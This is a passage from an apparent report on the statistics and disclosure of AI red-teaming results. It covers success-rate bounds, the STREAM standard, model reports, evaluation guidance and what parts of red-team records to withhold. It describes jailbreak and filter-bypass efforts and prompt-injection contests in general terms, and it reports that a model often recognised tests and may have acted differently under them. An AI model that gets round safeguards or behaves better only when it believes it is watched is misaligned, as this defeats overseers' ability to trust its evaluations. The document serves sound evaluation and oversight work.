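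The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. A team that wrote all its attacks in English has no bound for attacks in Zulu. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that even a change in the testers' instructions can shift the success rate. The bound also doesn't cover a determined attacker, who looks for an attack that works rather than drawing attacks at random.

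The attacks must also be independent, and often they aren't. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test prompts usually come in families of paraphrases, which tend to succeed or fail together. If the 300 attacks were 25 variants of each of 12 templates, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would carry about as much information as 88 independent attacks. The upper bound would then be roughly 3.4 per cent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the margin of error on widely used tests. Kaur also counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if each message builds on the last reply.

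Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. According to Kaur, the card reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

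Small differences between systems are weak evidence that their true rates differ. Suppose one system fails 3 of 300 tests and another fails none. If the two had the same true rate, all three failures would still fall on a single system about a quarter of the time. Kaur estimates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the standard formula for error bars in tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When no attacks succeed, the formula gives a margin of error of zero.

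To correct a clean result or a small difference, a reader needs the raw counts of attacks and successes, what the team treated as one attack, and which attacks came from the same template. The reader also needs to know how the team chose the attacks and how often the judge misses a success.

### Planning for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that teams define what they are measuring, ideally with a probabilistic threat model, and choose quantities that would support the claim they want to make. They also recommend checking that complying with each test request would be harmful. Teams should report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, and correct for these errors where they differ.

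The easiest way to follow this advice is for one team to run the same attacks, with the same number of tries, on both systems and to have people check the judge's verdicts on each. Comparing rates from two separate reports is much harder. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. A flawed comparison often can't be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing data wasn't enough.

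The distribution of goals is the hardest part to get right. Nobody outside the companies knows what real attackers ask for or how often, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. So most comparisons hold only for a particular list of requests. That is acceptable if readers can see the list, or at least learn how the team compiled it.

### Should red teams measure rates at all?

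Conversations that follow up a promising attack are not a fair sample, so they can't give a meaningful success rate. Many practitioners would say, though, that a red team's job is to find flaws. Majumdar and colleagues describe red-teaming as a team effort to improve a product, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts red teams' ability to adapt to the system they are testing as an advantage over fixed tests. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red-teaming serves as an "existence proof", and say their argument applies mainly to teams that report success rates for others to compare.

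The objection is most convincing for rare and severe harms. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.5 per cent harm rate against a 1 per cent rate by almost 14, but multiplies the odds of 0.05 per cent against 0.1 per cent by only 1.3. For a harm that rare, one reproducible example from a skilled tester is worth more than a few hundred clean prompts. For a common failure, such as an assistant that leaks an address in every tenth conversation, measuring the rate is useful and takes little effort.

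A skilled search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether it would have found a flaw if there had been one. Kaur imagines a search that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the search breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models instead, the odds drop by only a third. A team can estimate how often its search breaks unsafe models by running it on a model it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well the search did on them. Estimating how often a search breaks acceptable models is harder still.

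A purely qualitative finding needs no goal distribution and no error bars, but it does need documentation. The AI Flaw Report form already covers the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. The team should add:

- the complete conversation, and the harm that the output could do
- who judged it, and whether an expert checked the content if the harm depends on its being correct
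- how many times the team repeated the attack, and how many of those attempts worked
- how the team found the flaw, including roughly how long it searched and what else it tried

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly scores findings by their severity, how much they differ from known attacks, and whether they recur in independent trials.

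The number of repetitions matters most when a team tests whether a fix worked. If an attack works in 6 per cent of tries and is retested ten times, there is a better than even chance that it will fail every time, even if the developer has changed nothing. So even a team that only wants to find and fix flaws has to measure how often each one appears.

Comparing the number of flaws found is no more reliable than comparing success rates, because one red team may list each rewording of the same attack as a separate flaw.

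## What do reporting standards ask for, and do published reports meet them?

A developer can keep every log and error rate readers need to compare two systems but publish only a success rate. Reporting standards list what a model report should contain, which makes omissions easier to spot. Most of the standards below deal with benchmarks rather than red-teaming, so they need adapting, as does ABOUT ML itself.

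### STREAM and how it scores a report

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) presented version 1 in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and leading AI companies. The standard gives developers a three-page template to fill in and helps outsiders judge whether a model report has enough detail for them to assess the tests.

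The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets the minimum requirements, one point if it also meets a longer list, and no points if it misses the minimum. Some criteria are alternatives, with one set for answers graded by people and another for answers graded by a model, so no single test has to meet all 28.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a company uses a published benchmark and leaves out the human experts' scores, it gets no credit for them, even though readers could find them in the benchmark's original paper. The exception is dangerous details, which a company can withhold without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

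| Group (number of criteria) | What the report has to explain | Use for red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The threat model, which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a sample question with its answer | Carries over, with a sample attack instead of a question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number and format of questions, origin of the marking scheme, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | The grading criteria carry over; the number of questions becomes the number of attacks and tries |
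| Model elicitation (3) | Version tested, active safeguards, and methods used to bring out the model's full abilities | Carries over almost unchanged |
| Model performance (3) | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Applies only if the team reports a rate |
| Baseline performance (5) | How human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison | Needs a different baseline |
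| Results interpretation (5) | Overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, time allowed for review before release, and disagreements | Carries over |

One elicitation criterion is already close to red-teaming. To meet the minimum, a company has to name the safeguards active in each test and disclose whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it also has to describe how hard they tried or explain why they didn't try.

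McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example of a good answer for an imaginary company whose model has three safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a filter that blocks outputs containing certain keywords, and the removal of dangerous knowledge. The company's red team spent 240 hours over six weeks developing 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around the filter and 3 ways of recovering the removed knowledge, and then tried them. When the model refused many of the questions in one test, the safety team spent another 12 hours on methods for that test alone.

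The hours are particularly useful because a reader can compare them with the attacker's resources. In another of the standard's model answers, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A professional team that spent 240 hours has probably searched harder for jailbreaks than such a group would, but perhaps not harder than a government. The model answer with the hours omits how many of the 89 techniques worked. That is reasonable in a test of what a model knows, where jailbreaks are only a means of getting answers, but a red-teaming report would need the number.

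### What red-teaming would need from STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues limited version 1 of their standard to benchmarks. They expect many of its criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that meeting them all would not be enough, and that some may be unnecessary or need changes. They plan to update the standard as testing methods improve.

The criteria about people would transfer well to red-teaming. When experts grade answers, the company has to disclose how many there were, their qualifications and affiliations, and how it recruited them. A red-teaming report could include the same details about the attackers. The criterion on agreement between graders would have been useful at DEF CON, where the judges' rules changed during the event.

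The criterion on ruling abilities in or out is harder to adapt. In the model answer, the company registers a threshold with an outside body before the test. It will treat a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. This works because a model that fails the test would presumably also fail the real task, which is harder. A red team can't rule out a weakness this way, because an attack it didn't think of might work, but it can decide beforehand which findings would delay a release. For example, the shop's developer could promise not to launch the assistant if it gave away a real address in more than one of the 120 conversations.

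For most attacks, running the same attacks with the safeguards switched off, or sending the requests undisguised, would also be a more informative baseline than measuring how often a human expert would fall for them. STREAM has no criteria for the testers' instructions, the stopping rule, what the team counts as one attack, or whether a fix worked, so a version for red-teaming would need to add them.

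A STREAM score measures only how well a company reports a test, so it could get full marks for an honest description of a useless one. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard. Usually two of them graded each test independently and then settled disagreements with the third. The three researchers also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

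Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met partly or fully by at least one report, and 8 were met fully by at least one. The total is 23 rather than 28, probably because the researchers counted each set of alternatives as one criterion. No single report came close to this combined result on any test.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Example of something disclosed | Example of something left out |
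|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | That OpenAI had changed one benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions | What an easier answer format meant for another benchmark |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human experts' scores on a virology test | A sample question from a private test on biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals for the virology test | Human experts' scores |

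The virology test, in which models try to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, shows how much an omission can matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden o3's improvement.

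In the Gemini report, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the six results, Gemini did better than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The researchers acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. That result therefore deserves less weight, but leaving out the experts' scores still made Gemini's abilities look less striking.

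The private test in the Claude 4 report had 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done elsewhere.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, full details of how the testers brought out the model's abilities, or specific conditions under which the company would have given up its conclusion. The last two omissions are also serious for red-teaming. A company that reports its safeguards are adequate without having decided what would show otherwise can interpret almost any set of jailbreaks as tolerable.

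The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was presumably worse. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they knew each criterion's purpose but were not neutral about its value. They found that grading required some subjective judgement despite the detailed instructions. A difference of one or two criteria between reports therefore means little, but Gemini's report met 5 of the 19 criteria and the other two met 11 each, a gap too large for subjective grading to explain.

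### Red-teaming in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Reed and colleagues left red-teaming out of their comparison because version 1 doesn't cover it. Anthropic's more recent model reports illustrate what a reviewer can now learn about red-teaming, starting with the summaries that most readers see.

Anthropic's published reports are fairly clear about which system it tested. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

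The June 2026 report on the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also describes what happens when a safeguard triggers. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers (programs that screen conversations) detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both on tests such as writing exploits.

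A reviewer needs this information to interpret an attack on Fable 5. A useless answer to a hacking request may have come from Opus 4.8, while a disguised request that gets past the classifiers reaches a much stronger model. A single success rate for Fable 5 would combine results from both models, so a tester should log which model answered each time. Anthropic reports using both internal and external red-teaming on these safeguards.

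The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) covers tests on at least three set-ups. Anthropic tested how the model behaves as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) without the additional safeguards in customers' versions. It simulated an influence campaign using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Other findings concern the safeguards themselves. Each set-up suits its question. The helpful-only variant, for example, shows what someone could do after defeating the safety training, but a reader who took its result as a description of the public product would be badly wrong.

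Anthropic also included unflattering results. Among the models it compared as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, the model's results improved on biological weapons but worsened on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic reported these results separately, although a single average would have been more reassuring.

The most important red-teaming result in the summary is that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in the model's cybersecurity safeguards. This result is also the hardest to interpret. A reviewer would need to look in the detailed sections for how Anthropic defines "critical", who searched, how long they spent, what access they had, and how many less severe jailbreaks they found. Finding no critical jailbreak after two employees had searched for an afternoon would mean much less than finding none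 after outside experts had tried for months.

The date of testing also matters. Anthropic set a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms, which suggests it planned to narrow the margin later. An outsider who tests Opus 5.5 after such a change could succeed with attacks that failed in September, and both results could be correct. A reviewer would need the change log that Abraham and Bucknall recommend to know which filter each team tested.

 

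Anthropic has gone further than most standards require in measuring whether its models recognise tests. The blogger cheema (2026) examined the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. Of these, 43 per cent scored 6 or more, meaning that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32 and 36 per cent.

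Anthropic has been fairly criticised for publishing little or nothing on whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, or by how much. If it behaves better, its safety results are too favourable, and it suspected a test in 43 per cent of transcripts, which is enough to matter. Excluding those transcripts would not fully solve the problem, because the rest may differ in other ways, such as by containing simpler requests. But few outsiders could have raised the question if Anthropic had not published the percentage. These reports all come from one company, so they don't show what is normal in the industry.

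### Making the gaps visible

Readers of a single model report can notice what is missing only if they already know what it should contain. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on testing AI, has a public website called Evaluation Cards that shows the missing items next to the published ones. The site collects scores from papers, model reports and blog posts, and links each score to its source. If a developer has not published a score, the site's editors leave the cell empty rather than estimate a value. The site also shows results from developers and outsiders side by side, so readers can see when they differ.

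The coalition treats each published result as a claim and each empty field as "a claim not made". It asks developers to disclose the sampling settings, reasoning budget (how much a model may work through a problem before answering), output length, testing software and version, test set, number of attempts, and how they handled long inputs.

Some of the data comes from Every Eval Ever, a sister project that the coalition launched in February 2026 as a common format for reporting results. Developers and independent researchers can both submit results to it. Without a common format, two teams may use the same word, such as "attempts", for different things, and a reader would have to search both teams' documents to find out.

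The number of attempts would help a great deal in interpreting attack success rates, which can change considerably with a second or fiftieth try. But the coalition's list for developers has no field for the threat model, the active safeguards or the attackers' expertise. The site also organises its records by model, benchmark and measure. This structure would suit an automated attack on a fixed list of requests, but not an exercise in which twenty specialists improvised for a week.

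An empty field for a safety benchmark could mean that the company never ran the test, that it ran the test and kept a bad result private, or that nobody has added the published result yet. The coalition regards this silence as information, but it needs careful reading. A red-teaming version could separate the three cases by letting companies enter "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "unknown". An auditor would then know to ask for any result marked "tested but withheld".

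### Advice from governments and from Anthropic

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026) in July as guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance builds on a NIST document about automated benchmarks and explicitly excludes red-teaming. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

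Even so, it includes several things that a red team should record. Evaluators should note whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If they tried jailbreaks, they should describe the methods and their effects. They should keep complete logs from the tested model and the automatic judge, each labeled by purpose so that nobody mistakes a practice run for the final one. They should check a representative sample of the judge's verdicts against human verdicts. If the model's output mentions being in a test, they should report this and discuss how it could affect the result.

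The network's most useful advice for red-teaming is to develop a test on different questions from those used for the final result. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until the model performs well. If they then report the score on the same questions, it will be too high, because they chose the prompts that happened to suit those questions. The network suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the method, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result.

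A red team could do the same with its targets. Suppose the shop's testers want to measure how well a new attack extracts addresses, and they have 100 invented customers to try it on. They could experiment with 3, refine the wording on 75, and report the success rate only for the remaining 22. That rate would estimate how well the attack works on customers it was not designed around. With only 22 customers, the margin of error would be wide, so the team would probably want to invent more.

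The network also advises evaluators to record each change to the method, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they tried and rejected. This is close to ABOUT ML's idea of documenting work as it happens. The network also considers pre-registration best practice, but does not say how evaluators with little money should choose among these tasks.

An ISED post in the same network's series does discuss adversarial testing, mostly what to withhold about it. It says evaluators should make clear whether a result describes a single try or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. It also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage companies to game them.

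Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of how a model tends to behave. The network's guidance excludes such tests and is largely about capability, or what a model can do. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The user may want something harmful, or may ask an innocent question with a risky answer, such as the right dose of a drug.

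Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of such tests. When it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built". Readers therefore need to know who built the set and what is in it.

Red-teaming overlaps with both kinds of test but matches neither. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input, whereas a red team searches for the input that makes it do the wrong thing. A model can pass a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests and still fail when someone keeps rewording a single request. A red team can use guidance for fixed tests to record its system, settings and judge, but not its search. The 2024 question bank and PREP-Eval are more useful for recording the search.

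### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures a company's overall openness. A developer gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, on subjects such as training data, computing power, the model's risks and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 all the scored companies agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 the index team prepared the reports for six of the thirteen. Companies that won't submit a report are likely to be less transparent, so including them lowers the average even if no company has become more secretive.

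The lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, account for only some of the difference. Each scored 14, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 45. The rest could be due to harder indicators, other changes in the group of companies, or less disclosure. Separating these causes would require comparing the same companies on the indicators that stayed the same. The headline figures are good evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025, but weaker evidence that it had become much worse.

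The total is also a poor guide to a company's red-teaming, because most indicators cover other subjects. A reviewer would have to look at the individual indicators on risks and safeguards.

### How much stricter are they than ABOUT ML?

ABOUT ML and the newer standards share many questions. All of them cover the identity of the model or system, and most cover how the developer tested it. ABOUT ML's question about labellers' instructions is close to STREAM's criterion on graders' instructions. ABOUT ML also covers where data came from, what its collectors earned and whether the developer consulted the people affected, which hardly appear in STREAM or the network's guidance.

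The newer standards are stricter mainly because their questions are harder to answer vaguely. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues avoided asking whether a report describes how a test was developed, and asked instead about details such as the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers. ABOUT ML's "Describe the testing methodology" is the kind of prompt they wanted to avoid. STREAM also sets a minimum for each answer, which ABOUT ML deliberately does not, and outsiders can score a report without the company's permission. Evaluation Cards addresses another weakness of ABOUT ML, which is that readers may never learn which questions a company skipped.

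ABOUT ML has only one question about attacks, which is whether anyone checked the service for robustness against them. That question could be rewritten in STREAM's format. The developer would earn half a point for stating the threat model, the exact system and active safeguards, the numbers of attacks and successes, and who or what judged the attacks. A full point would also require reporting the attackers' expertise, instructions and hours, the judge's error rates, the findings that would have delayed release, and the results of retesting any fixes.

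A developer whose only check was one engineer typing five rude messages could no longer just answer "yes". It would have to report that it tried five attacks with no particular attacker in mind. It might still earn the point if it disclosed all of this, since the score is for disclosure, but readers would know how little testing the developer had done.

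## Which parts of the record can be published?

The more a team publishes about a red-teaming exercise, the more easily outsiders can check it. But some parts of the record could help an attacker, spoil the test for later use or expose a customer's private details. STREAM lets companies withhold dangerous details that an independent body has seen, but its first version doesn't cover red-teaming, so it doesn't settle which parts of an attack count as dangerous. Governments haven't settled this either. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of the international measurement network agree that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but they list what evaluators should and shouldn't share as an open question.

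### Reasons for withholding

Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can copy it. ISED warns that publishing everything about red-team tests would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Publishing an attack on one company's model can also endanger another company's customers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which people attacked AI agents through hidden instructions. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models.

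Publishing test items can also ruin the test, because they may end up in later models' training data. Some evaluators add a distinctive string of characters to their test files, which can help them detect whether a model has seen the test. Holding back a few items is not enough, because a developer can use the published items to generate many similar ones for training. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of items to reduce the risk substantially, and says they still disagree about how much to withhold.

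Transcripts raise a different problem, because the transcript of a successful attack contains what the attacker wanted. For the shop's assistant, that is a customer's address. For a test about biological weapons, it could be usable instructions, which would still be dangerous if the attacker's messages were deleted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also worries about "attention hazards", where a report gives people the idea for a misuse they hadn't considered.

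Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as system prompts, filter designs and training data. It can be hard to tell whether they are withholding something for this reason or another. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends keeping certain training data private because of misuse, attention hazards and proprietary concerns, so a reader who is refused the data doesn't know which reason led to the refusal.

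### What ABOUT ML says about security and trade secrets

ABOUT ML takes its firmest position on trade secrets. Partnership on AI's *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation* acknowledges that companies fear losing intellectual property, but warns against using this fear as a "blanket excuse" for leaving things out, since companies could then hide information that the public needs. The project also aimed to identify areas in which every company should be willing to share information.

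The Partnership on AI calls disclosure "a fine line to walk" when it comes to security. When a company documents its protections, other organisations can learn to secure their own systems, but hackers can read the same document. Describing a system's blind spots also shows people how to game it. The Partnership recommended that the industry work out which kinds of information are low risk and which are high risk, but did not attempt to do so itself.

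Applying this passage to red-teaming stretches it, because the Partnership was thinking mostly of documents that reveal how a developer built a system. An attacker would still have to devise an attack from those, whereas a red-teaming record contains attacks that already work. The argument for withholding some of the record is therefore stronger than any ABOUT ML considered, but the argument against blanket excuses still applies in full.

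ABOUT ML also recommends preparing a detailed internal document together with a less sensitive public one. For a red team, this would mean deciding what to publish while planning the exercise, before anyone knows how embarrassing the results will be.

### The case for openness

People who favour openness argue that secrecy hides weak tests as well as dangerous knowledge. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers are expected to release more evidence for more important claims. A paper on image recognition, for example, usually comes with its code, the model's weights and a fixed set of test images. But a claim that outside experts found no dangerous abilities in a new model may come with only a few paragraphs of prose, even though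 a company may release the model because of that claim.

The ranking behind this argument is the researchers' own judgement. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the most important safety tests often involve the most dangerous material. But danger doesn't explain every gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues say the usual gaps include the instructions to raters and the reasons for choosing a threshold, neither of which would normally help anyone build a weapon.

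Access to the material often exposes a bad test. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read a set of supposedly harmful requests, they discovered that one was about dating apps. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automatic judge the researchers tried. An expert might notice such answers in the transcripts but could not detect them from a success rate alone.

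Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HELM Safety* that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five unnamed models. They also objected that the wider research community could not corroborate the pre-release tests that evaluators such as METR had run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The other main argument is that defenders learn from shared findings. If one attack works on several companies' models, a defence against it is useful to all of them. *GreyZone* (2026) compared four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in ten applications, and together the services covered only 18. Its researchers released all their materials so that others could improve such services. But sellers can now tune their products to these 46 scenarios, so a higher score next year may overstate how much a service has improved.

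### Which fields are really in dispute?

The disagreement over publication covers only part of the record. The Frontier Model Forum and ISED both want evaluators to publish a test's purpose, general method and limitations. The Forum also wants them to publish the testers' expertise, and ISED wants margins of error and conflicts of interest. Publishing this information would not ordinarily help an attacker.

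The number of attempts is also safe to publish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that the model's developer commissioned from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The attack software made up to 200 attempts in each scenario, each a single user message, possibly in a new conversation. The judge was either a language model with a list of criteria or a fixed check of the system's state. These details help a reader interpret the success rate and give an attacker almost nothing, so a company can't fairly cite safety as a reason to omit them.

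Four fields are harder:

- **The test prompts.** Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, published a set of unambiguously harmful questions, including some about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private. A plain question reveals far less than its answer, so protecting the test from contamination is usually a better reason to withhold it than danger is. This changes if the prompt includes a working jailbreak.
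- **The methods used to bring out a model's full abilities.** Many experts told the Frontier Model Forum that evaluators should publish these, but there was no consensus. The Forum restricts the details to trusted experts and suggests that the public could learn the hours spent or the general technique. STREAM expects more in the model report itself.
- **The full threat model.** In biology, a complete description of the attacker's route to harm may come close to a plan. For the shop's assistant, it is one sentence.
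- **The name of the model.** The Frontier Model Forum generally favours naming it, but not if this would draw attention to an especially vulnerable model that isn't yet public.

Some experts want developers in every field to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though this is disputed. Their reasoning seems right to the extent that the test was good, because details of a task the model failed are less useful to an attacker than details of one it completed. Developers also use these claims to justify releasing a model, so readers have the most need to check them.

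### Three ways of dividing the record

The three schemes below each have a public level and at least one restricted level, but they start from different assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are for tests of biological risk, including red-teaming. ISED's guidance covers evaluations in general, and the proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues covers papers submitted to NeurIPS.

| | Frontier Model Forum | ISED | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
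|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Share widely only with high confidence that it is safe | Share as much as possible | Match the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can examine |
| The public sees | Research question, general methods, testers' expertise, main findings, limitations | Purpose, methods, system settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | By default, prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, in enough detail to rerun the test |
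| Trusted outsiders see | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis | Jailbreak methods and other sensitive details, under controls | Material too risky to publish, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions |
| Most restricted level | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, for those who need them to act | Detailed findings for the developer, including vulnerabilities | No outsider sees the evidence, and the authors must weaken the claim |

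The Frontier Model Forum lets disclosure depend on the result. For example, if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is sensible for a single test, but across many tests it would skew what the public sees, because most of the detailed reports would be reassuring. A team could reduce this problem by registering beforehand what it will publish after good and bad results. The Forum also allows a vulnerability to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

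ISED is more useful on what to publish in place of withheld material. It says an evaluator with a dangerous dataset should explain how it was created and validated, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps add invented examples. But it also tells evaluators to withhold every feature of a test that could help malicious actors. Read literally, this could include success rates, since they show an attacker which model to choose. A cautious evaluator could therefore follow the guidance and publish very little, even though the guidance favors transparency.

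Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors would list each safety claim in a paper, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and the level of disclosure they want. They would also describe the system, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. If they couldn't show the evidence even to confidential reviewers, they would have to "right-scale" the claim by reducing it to what others can verify. They could still mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

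Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model and three claims:

- Training keeps the model below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. Confidential reviewers examine the evidence.
- On a public set of prompts, the model's refusal rate goes from 71 to 94 per cent. Anyone can rerun the test.
- Ninety days of monitoring after release showed no escalation of incidents. Nobody outside can check this, so it counts only as context.

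The imaginary reviewers accept the first claim with caveats. The automatic judge's verdicts differed from those of most human judges on about 8 per cent of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the result with the threshold. They also had not tested the model as an agent. An ordinary summary would probably have omitted both facts. Because the example is invented, it explains the procedure but is not evidence that real reviewers would catch such problems.

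Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that AI companies can publish outside NeurIPS, and reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but most of the red-teaming results that accompany a new model appear in model reports, which no conference reviews. Right-scaling is still a good rule for reading those reports. If a company says it found no serious jailbreaks but lets nobody outside examine the test, the result is background information and a poor basis for calling the safeguards adequate.

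### Public results from private tests

Gray Swan publishes the results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical weapons. The figure is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone can reuse the charts and their data under an open licence.

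Having one organisation run the same benchmark on many models avoids some of the problems of comparing separate reports. But outsiders who can't read the items can't check that each request is harmful, or that the judge is equally accurate on every model. Gray Swan could let an independent body inspect the items, or publish a few that it no longer uses. The secrecy is also incomplete, because an evaluator testing a closed model through its API has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. The evaluator therefore also needs the developer's promise not to train on them.

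Outside inspection is more important because Gray Swan sells tests to some of the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026, pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The policy is a good sign, but it doesn't let a reader check whether a customer's model got an easier test.

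The company also runs public and private attack contests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. In the private arenas, vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

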